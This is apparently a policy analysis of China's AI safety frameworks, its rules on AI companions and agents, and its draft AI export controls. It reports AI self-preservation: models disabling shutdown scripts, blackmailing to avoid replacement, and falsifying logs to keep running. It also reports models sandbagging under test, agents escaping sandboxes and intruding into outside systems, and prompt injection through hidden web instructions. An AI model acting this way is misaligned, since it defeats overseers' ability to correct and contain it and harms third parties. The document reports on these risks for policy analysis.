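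The pace picked up in 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that scholars at Nanjing University released a short "basic law" in April, with principles that more specific rules could build on. In July, Xi called for new laws and systems to monitor risk, according to Trivium China's *Regulating Open Source*. AI Safety in China (2026) covered expert draft laws again in October. The courts were also filling gaps. In September, the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, according to Samm Sacks, a China researcher at New America, in the newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026). Academics with government ties want to go further and make providers prove they did not cause the damage.

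On 3 November 2026 an official from the NDRC's high-technology department announced that the government was accelerating legislation on the development and use of AI models. The Korean broadcaster SBS reports that the legislation will cover areas ranging from data to computing power. The official said that developers and operators should strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government also plans to monitor AI's effects on employment and provide a safety net for affected workers. The announcement is weak evidence that a law is close, since the State Council had already promised one in 2023.

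### Why Beijing waited

The most familiar explanation for the postponement is the wish for growth. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a government that relied increasingly on AI to drive the economy after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Legislative plans from the same year showed no hurry to pass an AI law. But a law need not slow developers down. The 2024 scholars' draft would have removed a legal risk for them by settling most questions about copyrighted training data. The wish for growth therefore better explains why Beijing avoided a strict law than why it passed no law at all.

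What regulators did is more consistent with a wish to keep rules flexible. Geopolitechs observes that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding laws and kept its influence through annual updates of the framework. Lawmakers likewise put AI provisions into an existing law. Experts can rewrite a framework every year as the technology changes, whereas an AI law written in 2023 would have predated most of what TC260 now considers dangerous. The NDRC's plan is meant to keep some of this flexibility through regular reviews, revisions of outdated provisions and "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment under supervision.

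Rivalry between agencies is a plausible reason for the delay, but it is poorly documented. Zhou complains of weak coordination and unclear authority, and his team's proposal for a National AI Office shows that the problem was already familiar in 2023. A comprehensive law would have to specify which agency is in charge, which gives every agency a reason to fight over it. This evidence shows that authority was divided, but not that any agency held up the law. Divided authority is also Zhou's reason for wanting a comprehensive law. He concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one yet, which may have made delay easier.

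SBS, drawing partly on Bloomberg, links the NDRC's 2026 announcement to fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks, social disruption and losing control of AI, and also mentions recent warnings from Silicon Valley. The warnings from Anthropic's staff and chief executive that dominated the American debate in September came two months after Xi called for new laws, so they cannot have started the process, although they may have added urgency.

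### Who wrote the frameworks, and for whom

TC260 has published every version of the framework during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, with the CAC's backing. For version 1.0, the committee collected input from companies and researchers. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, organised the drafting of 2.0, and the acknowledgments include leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The drafters of 3.0 included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Korean outlet OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part in drafting 3.0.

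| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Loss of control | AI might develop self-awareness and escape human control | People must keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Models reportedly refuse shutdown, deceive testers and break out of test environments |
| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
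| Main practical addition | General countermeasures | Five risk levels and guidance for each stage of a system's life | Risk management for AI agents |

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that 2.0 was mostly for readers in China, although the frameworks come with official English translations. TC260 released it at a domestic event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Chinese diplomats also use the frameworks. The day after 3.0 came out, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when journalists asked about the American warnings (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

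### Loss of control, from the future to the present

Version 1.0 described loss of control as an extreme scenario and listed it among AI's indirect effects on society. Version 2.0 discussed it at much greater length, and an appendix on trustworthy AI began with the need for human control at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0 and thought it had brought existential risk into policy considerations.

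TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes loss of control as a fault of existing models. Its list of inherent model risks runs from false output to behaviour that departs from what developers expect. To complete a task, a model may take system privileges and outside resources without permission, get around safeguards, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box lists reported cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also calls for vigilance over recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, because people might no longer be able to foresee or control where it leads.

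The treatment of weapons has changed less evenly. According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 warned that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 explained that terrorists could get this knowledge from AI systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, and it asked developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons and on missiles out of training. In November 2025, a white paper on arms control from the State Council's information office called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI. The preface to version 3.0 lists automated cyberattacks, online harm that spreads to the physical world and AI self-improvement as new dangers, but not weapons.

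Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They found its remedy unsatisfying because it asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove safeguards and that no developer can update every copy. But the same paragraph also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules and users cannot adjust them. This balance fits the government's support for open-source AI, which it had reaffirmed two months earlier.

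On jobs, version 1.0 said little more than that AI was changing "traditional views on employment". Version 2.0 said plainly that labour would lose value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. Version 3.0 again lists disruption of the structure of society among the risks of AI, and the NDRC's plan to monitor employment suggests that the economic ministries share this concern.

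Version 3.0 also has features that are unlikely to have come from foreign safety advocates. It classifies other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off chips and software. OhmyNews reports that the framework also covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and that its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides.

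### What the frameworks require

Many of the countermeasures are practical. Version 2.0 recommends ways to restore an earlier version of a model, checks on outside tools and "one-click control" for emergencies. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes its five risk levels, which run from low to "extremely serious". Regulators in each sector are to assign these levels according to how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, version 3.0 recommends a unique identity, the fewest permissions the task allows and human approval for high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear any processes still running.

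The framework itself does not oblige any company to do this. Version 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training, but it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access, as the analyst Poe Zhao points out in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such access in the United States, but it is not law there either.

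The frameworks can gain force later through standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

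So far this has done more for established concerns, such as labelling, than for extreme ones. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, a week after 2.0, did not explicitly address frontier risks, meaning those of the most capable models. Only a standard on loss of control, with tests that a model can fail, would show that the authorities take that risk as seriously as political content.

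### How CAICT ranked the risk

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave the clearest account of priorities in a report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025. The report ranks risks by how severe and likely the harm is, and how mature the technology is. Harm that is severe, likely and already visible in current systems gets high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, but the harm is fairly small. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature.

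This method ranks a possible catastrophe below a chatbot that leaks customer data. It also arguably counts one fact twice, since the risk seems remote largely because the technology is immature. CAICT does call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but its evidence on frontier risks is thin. It illustrates the danger of AI becoming self-aware with a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. The report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China found this omission surprising because CAICT's president had stressed those risks in public.

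CAICT put more work into the risk of cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. When testers used advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

CAICT's other testing has moved away from loss of control. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but an update in May 2025 reported only on false output, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values. Those priorities may already be out of date, since ten months later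 TC260 described models that refuse shutdown and deceive testers as reported fact.

### Foreign research in the wording

Some of those reported facts came from abroad. Version 3.0 cites only "industry reports" for the models that disabled their shutdown scripts. But a second CAICT report, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* (2026), had described the same behaviour eight months earlier and named the source as Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. CAICT also cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid replacement or shutdown in 84 percent of runs.

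The same report recommends foreign methods for catching deceptive models. One is the British group Apollo Research's "honeypot" test, which hides an evaluation inside an ordinary task. ChinAI notes that the report's four authors had ties to CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance, so people close to government had read this research. Xinhua does not name CAICT among the drafters of 3.0, and the two teams may have read Palisade's findings separately. Either way, the shutdown example almost certainly started with a foreign safety organisation.

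Other phrases have closer sources in China. The principle in 3.0 that AI should always remain under human control repeats Xi's 2023 initiative. The preface also promises answers to four "questions of the era", probably a reference to the questions about AI that Xi raised in his July speech. The American warnings of September 2026 came too late to have much effect on a text that TC260 published in mid-month.

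Foreign researchers also had access to experts around the CAC. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. It covers weapons misuse and loss of control over superintelligence, and proposes international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. AI Safety in China says the report could shape the CAC's views, but notes that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mention AI. Well-connected Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao, who had signed joint statements on AI risk with foreign colleagues, were also pressing for attention to extreme risks.

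By September 2026, Sacks thought a reader could easily mistake a new CAC-linked report on frontier risk for an American or European memo. Shared evidence may account for much of the resemblance. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them.

Chinese drafters would probably have included loss of control in the frameworks for domestic reasons anyway. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. But domestic reasons cannot explain the details about shutdown scripts, which came from experiments on American models. On this record, the foreign contribution was to supply evidence, which Chinese drafters chose to use in a document without legal force. The document could gain some legal force through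 the mandatory national standard on AI agent safety that China has begun to draft.

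## The rules on AI companions and AI agents, 2025–2026

TC260 listed dependence on AI companions as a risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The CAC published draft measures on 27 December, and the final, binding version took effect on 15 July 2026, ten months after the risk was listed. Regulation of AI agents has moved more slowly. Several agencies warned about AI agents in early 2026 and three issued a joint policy in May, but a binding safety standard was still being drafted in September.

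### American lawsuits and Chinese precedents

Chinese regulators already had rules to curb dependence on technology. Children face strict limits on video games and may not use their phones during school, and mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the draft as the first time the country has applied its anti-addiction rules to AI. The 2023 measures on generative AI mentioned addiction, but regulators added no details and did not enforce the clause.

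The draft also dealt with suicide, for which the best-known cases were American. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued Google and Character.ai, a service for talking to AI characters. She alleged that one of the characters had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the parties later settled. Singer and Sheehan write that people in Chinese policy circles often cite this case, and that their attention to it led TC260 to include dependence in its framework. As of February 2026, they knew of no similarly publicized incident in China. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, Jia and Long (2026) also mention media reports that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent.

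American law may have contributed too. In October 2025, about ten weeks before the draft, California's governor signed a law that requires companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after three hours. The Chinese draft set the limit at two hours. Both also require companies to direct users at risk of self-harm towards help. Singer and Sheehan suspect that the similarities are not a coincidence, because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful. But China had limited children's screen time for years, and TC260 had named the risk of addiction a month before California acted, so the case for American influence is stronger on self-harm than on addiction. Any American influence would have come from bereaved families and state legislators, who were not trying to prevent a catastrophe.

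The two countries also justify and enforce their rules differently. Xin Yanyan (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. Xin argues that American legislators leave people free to choose a relationship with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and want to protect their relationships with other people. California lets users sue for damages, whereas in China the CAC supervises the companies.

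### What changed after the consultation

The CAC issued the draft alone and took comments on it until 25 January 2026. The NDRC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator joined it in signing the final measures on 10 April. The table compares the CAC's draft text with the final duties, as set out in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

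| Subject | December draft | Measures in force since July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users | Only continuing emotional interaction; customer service, question-answering, work, education and research tools are exempt |
| Users who speak of suicide | A person takes over the conversation; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
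| Training models on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Minors | Companion services need a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other services need a guardian's consent for under-14s |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a prompt to take a break | Every two hours, a reminder of the time spent |
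| The rule's own fines | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; up to 200,000 yuan if users' life or health suffers |

Companies' requests can only be inferred from the changes. The CAC dropped or narrowed the duties that would have burdened them most. Almost all of them train their models on conversations with users, and Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the consent requirement would be among the first to be dropped. They also doubted that the CAC would impose such strict rules on every chatbot in China, since this would hurt the country's competitiveness. AI Safety in China likewise concludes that the final text leaves out what industry would have struggled to do at scale.

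Some of these changes may also be better for users. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The government also had its own reason not to restrict companion apps too heavily. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, point out that the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for developing these apps faster.

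The final version is stricter than the draft on children in some ways and looser in others. AI Safety in China says that it strengthened their protection, and its ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors is stricter than anything in the draft. Providers must also offer separate modes for different age groups. But the draft required a guardian's consent for every minor, while a 15-year-old can now use the remaining companion services without it. The final version also dropped a restriction meant to protect older people. The draft would have stopped companies from imitating an elderly user's relatives, but Latham & Watkins list only guidance, risk warnings and timely help among the final duties.

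The final rules kept the draft's user thresholds for security assessments unchanged. A provider must send an assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Every provider, whatever its size, also needs an assessment before launch and after a major change in technology. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, how old they are and how the company handles emergencies. App stores must check that a service has met these requirements before listing it.

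The rule's scope still depends largely on what counts as emotional interaction, since most chatbots can offer sympathy when asked. While the rule was still a draft, Hong Yanqing, the law professor who had welcomed the framework's attention to extreme risks, suggested that it cover conversations that meet two of three conditions: the system actively detects the user's emotions, what it detects changes its answers, and it replies in a consistently empathetic style. TC260 has made the security of these services one of its standards priorities for 2026, so a technical standard may settle the question. Dong and Wang also want regulators to take users' mental health into account, because the measures define vulnerable people only by age.

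### From companions to robots

In early December 2026 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots, and emotional dependence was again a central concern. According to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, the draft would ban robots from encouraging dependence and would restrict "excessive companionship". A robot would have to identify itself as a machine whenever it is switched on and get explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact. Users would be able to turn off its emotional modes with one click.

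The standard's nearest sources are Chinese. In its draft rules on companions, the CAC had already told companies not to make dependence a design goal. The science ministry's guidelines, issued earlier in 2026, said that robot developers must not optimise for longer use or deeper attachment. In April, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan et al., 2026) also predicted something like this standard, reading the spring's rules on companions, virtual humans and robots as a single effort to address the same risk, first on screens and then in the physical world. The ministry says that no foreign government or international organisation has a comparable standard. If that is true, there was little abroad to copy.

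Three of the country's leading robot makers, Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, helped write the draft, so companies had a say before the public consultation began. Some researchers and internet users suspect that officials worried about falling marriage and birth rates also want to keep single life from becoming too comfortable. That motive would fit the ban on virtual partners only loosely, since the ban protects minors and leaves single adults free to use them.

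### OpenClaw and the May policy

AI agents became a public issue in China through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026. AI Safety in China traces the official response. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March the national computer emergency response centre described the dangers more fully, including malicious plug-ins, agents that misread what their users want, and web pages with hidden instructions that trick an agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users that the software could spread misinformation.

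These warnings reached the general public. Posts about the manual had more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency centre's warning over 100,000 times. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software safely, while an industry alliance began testing the cloud companies that host it.

This work began before OpenClaw sped it up. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed agent safety commitments in early February, and agent security standards were already in preparation. On 20 March TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. Concordia AI, which works with foreign safety researchers, later joined the group. This gives people familiar with the foreign debate a formal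 role in drafting standards, although it is too early to tell what they can achieve.

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) says that agents were spreading fast and brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". It also says that the government wanted more agents, to meet the "AI+" plan's target of over 70 percent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) quotes Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer, who thinks the policy was chiefly for government bodies, state firms and big platforms that needed rules before they could run pilots.

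The policy sorts an agent's decisions into those that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may take alone. Users keep the final say in every case. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves.

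Foreign readers noticed a different passage, which names loss of control as a security risk. Reuters translates the phrase as "operational loss of control" and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) as "loss of operational control". The policy lists it last, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities, which suggests it refers to an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its permissions. Like *anquan*, the Chinese word *shikong* (失控) depends on context, and it is less dramatic than "loss of control" can sound in English. The CAC also used it in Article 3 of the companion draft, on preventing the "misuse and loss of control" of such services, when nobody expected companion chatbots to take over.

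The passage cannot be a response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that happened in July, two months after the policy came out. Domestic sources are enough to explain the wording. TC260's framework had discussed loss of control since 2024, and Chinese researchers were finding similar behaviour in their own tests. In one study by a Beijing university and China Mobile, agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Eight of the ten models in the study misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. TC260 had also published a 90-page report on agents that spring, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats were practical, such as data leaks and failures that spread from one system to another, but the report also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways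 for people to intervene.

### After the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. China's state security ministry issued a public warning about the episode, translated by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics. The ministry opens with lines that an escaping AI might speak, tells readers that their phone or computer could be the next target, and stresses that mainstream American models failed to handle the malicious code. Hugging Face did say that it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more restricted American models proved less useful. The ministry could therefore use the incident both to warn about AI and to promote Chinese technology.

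Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, described the danger in more technical terms on 1 September. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, Wang called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), get around safety limits and attack production systems outside. All three had happened in July. Part of the description also fits a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. But the attack on outside systems points to the OpenAI case. Reuters does not report that Wang named it, so the connection is an inference from the wording and timing, which are both unusually close. Version 3.0 of the framework described the same sequence two weeks later.

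Other officials were more worried about what Americans might do with such models. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He proposed strengthening AI security in all areas. An outside safety advocate could agree with much of this, but a minister can reach the same position by thinking about foreign hackers, without considering whether developers might lose control of an AI.

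The July intrusion also cast doubt on a view that had been common in China. Geopolitechs reported in May that many Chinese experts thought American fears about agents depended on unrealistic assumptions of unlimited resources and permissions. They argued that in practice people could restrain an agent by capping its computing power and credit, restricting its access or shutting it down. According to the state security ministry, however, OpenAI's model found weaknesses in the systems around it and used them to get out. Limits on permissions help less against an agent that can find a way past them. Outside safety advocates had been saying something close to this, but in July Chinese officials received news of an accident, which they did not need advocates to interpret.

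### How far the duties reach

Companies that offer AI companions now have specific legal duties and can be fined for ignoring them, while developers of agents have far fewer duties. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report, says that the May policy requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the policy's full text, however, this is a goal for the industry, set in a passage on improving development tools, with no penalty for missing it. The policy also calls for research into testing agents' security, but it doesn't set any tests that an agent must pass before release.

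Tests for the more extreme risks are still incomplete. In February 2026, after a year of narrower testing, CAICT added deception, loss of control and agents to its safety benchmark. The test categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. In its first results, which covered agents that run on personal devices, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

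The rules are weakest before an AI system is released to the public. OpenAI's agents escaped at this stage, during an internal test. China's 2023 measures exempt it, and Latham & Watkins expect the companion measures to do the same. The main exception is a set of rules on ethics reviews that the industry ministry and nine other bodies published on 2 April. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. But Latham & Watkins describe the high-risk projects as activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, so a project does not need a second review simply because its model is very capable.

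The mandatory standard on agent safety could close some of this gap. Reuters reported in mid-September that drafting had begun, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. The May policy had already supported binding standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security before the July intrusion, but the intrusion may still have persuaded officials to hurry or to cover more sectors. For the risks that concern outside safety advocates, the most important choice is whether the standard will apply to unreleased agents that a company uses only on its own systems.

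## The draft export controls on AI models, October 2026

Most of China's AI rules apply to services for people in China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a list of AI technologies that companies could export only with a licence or not at all. The list includes the weights (trained parameters) of the strongest models, which Chinese developers have often published for anyone to download.

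### Why openness suited China

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that openness helped Chinese developers compete while they were catching up with American ones. They gave up revenue by publishing their models' weights and designs, but gained trust, name recognition and users around the world. Outside programmers could also build products on the models, which made the models harder to replace.

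Open weights also made China's shortage of computing power less of a handicap abroad. A company with a closed model needs enough chips to serve every user, but people who download an open model run it on their own hardware.

Open models brought the government goodwill, particularly in poorer countries. It reaffirmed its support for open-source AI in July 2026, but by then the commerce ministry was asking companies whether foreigners should be able to download their best models at all. In its Q&A on the October draft, the ministry still promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

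### What changed in the summer

The talks began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry led them, and participants included NDRC officials and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI). Three people with knowledge of the meetings said officials had discussed limiting foreign access to closed models and some open-weight ones, possibly only for future releases, according to a Reuters report relayed by World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Officials also considered treating leaks of core AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

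One reason for the change was that Chinese models had become more valuable. DeepSeek's R1 won foreign users in 2025 with its low cost, and in 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came close to the best American models while remaining cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further. A country that is behind loses little by publishing its work, but it loses more as it catches up.

Officials also feared that foreigners would buy the companies themselves. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and a security review led by the NDRC later forced the two to reverse the deal. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the summer consultations were partly about keeping leading start-ups out of Western hands. The law firm Han Kun wrote in April 2026 that regulators had already been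 examining transfers of core AI technology more closely since 2025.

The third reason was concern about cyberattacks. Reuters' sources said Beijing was worried that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws that the United States might use against China. Restricting Chinese exports would not stop Mythos, but if officials expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities, they had a reason to decide early who should have access to those models.

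The United States had meanwhile set a precedent. In June, the US government wanted to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and it made the company temporarily suspend service worldwide because Anthropic could not immediately verify users' nationality. The government soon withdrew the order. Chinese trade officials were following the case, and a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities listed the withdrawal among its main items on 6 July.

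At that stage there was no official text, only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal for "tiered governance" from a roundtable of legal scholars. Gradient Flow describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft also has tiers, and the commerce ministry says its exemptions reflect "tiered and classified" management. That is a stock phrase in Chinese regulation, so it does not show that the ministry took the idea from the scholars. The draft does not adopt the strictest option, since it would not ban exporting any general-purpose model merely for being very capable.

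### What Announcement 48 did

The two ministries' proposal, Announcement 48, would amend an existing catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export unlisted technologies without a licence but must still record the contract.

The ministries have revised this catalogue several times since 2001, often in response to a dispute or a new Chinese strength. In 2020 they added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. In July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China believed it led the world in these technologies.

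Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biopharmaceuticals. It would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17. The prohibited ones include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and advanced agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The restricted ones include the core technology of large models, tools for finding software vulnerabilities, computing clusters, and the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below.

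These controls are still proposals, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. Exports that have begun but are not complete also count. The duty applies when a company

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad;
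- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party, so that the technology does too; or
- does anything else that the ministry later specifies.

Companies register by filing, without waiting for approval, and decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this registration duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before it settles the final version. The ministry likewise says it wants to gauge demand for these exports. ChinaTalk also notes that the change-of-control trigger fits the Manus case. Under the final rules, a similar sale could need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad first.

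### Which transfers count as exports

The ministry counts restricted technology as exported only if it leaves China. A foreigner can therefore use a restricted model without anyone having exported it.

| What the developer of a restricted model does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an interface for other software | Outside the controls on large models |
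| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices abroad | Outside the controls on large models |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run independently | An export; needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export; automatic licence proposed |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the AI controls |

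The first and third rows can apply to the same service. If a company's customers abroad only send questions to a model and receive answers, they get none of the restricted technology. But if the company has moved the weights to a data centre in another country to answer them faster, that move is an export. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) therefore advises companies to document what crosses the border, whatever they call the service. It also notes that the ministry has not defined "lightweight".

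The exclusion for public technology covers weights that a company has already released, but a new open-weight model is not public until someone publishes it, so its first release would need a licence. The ministry says it would grant the licence almost as soon as the company applied, but the procedure for this does not exist yet. ChinaTalk thinks the draft gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rule is final.

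It is less clear whether a developer must register a new open release now. Developers must register when they license technology for use abroad, and open models usually come with a licence. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

### Any one of three tests

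News reports differ on which models the draft would restrict. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. On this reading, a company could publish a model of any size as long as it wasn't trained on important data.

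The draft's wording, as ChinaTalk sets it out, does not support this. It restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- its capabilities are at a "global leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

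National Law Review and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treat these as alternatives. A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", whatever their size. China's internet regulator defines the term broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

The two exceptions to the data entry confirm that it applies independently of the other three tests. The first covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second covers models for which important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material, provided that the developer has taken security measures, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data have not substantially improved its ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that a model excused under this entry can still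 fall under the other tests. The draft would prohibit the export of any model that is trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and then used to provide services.

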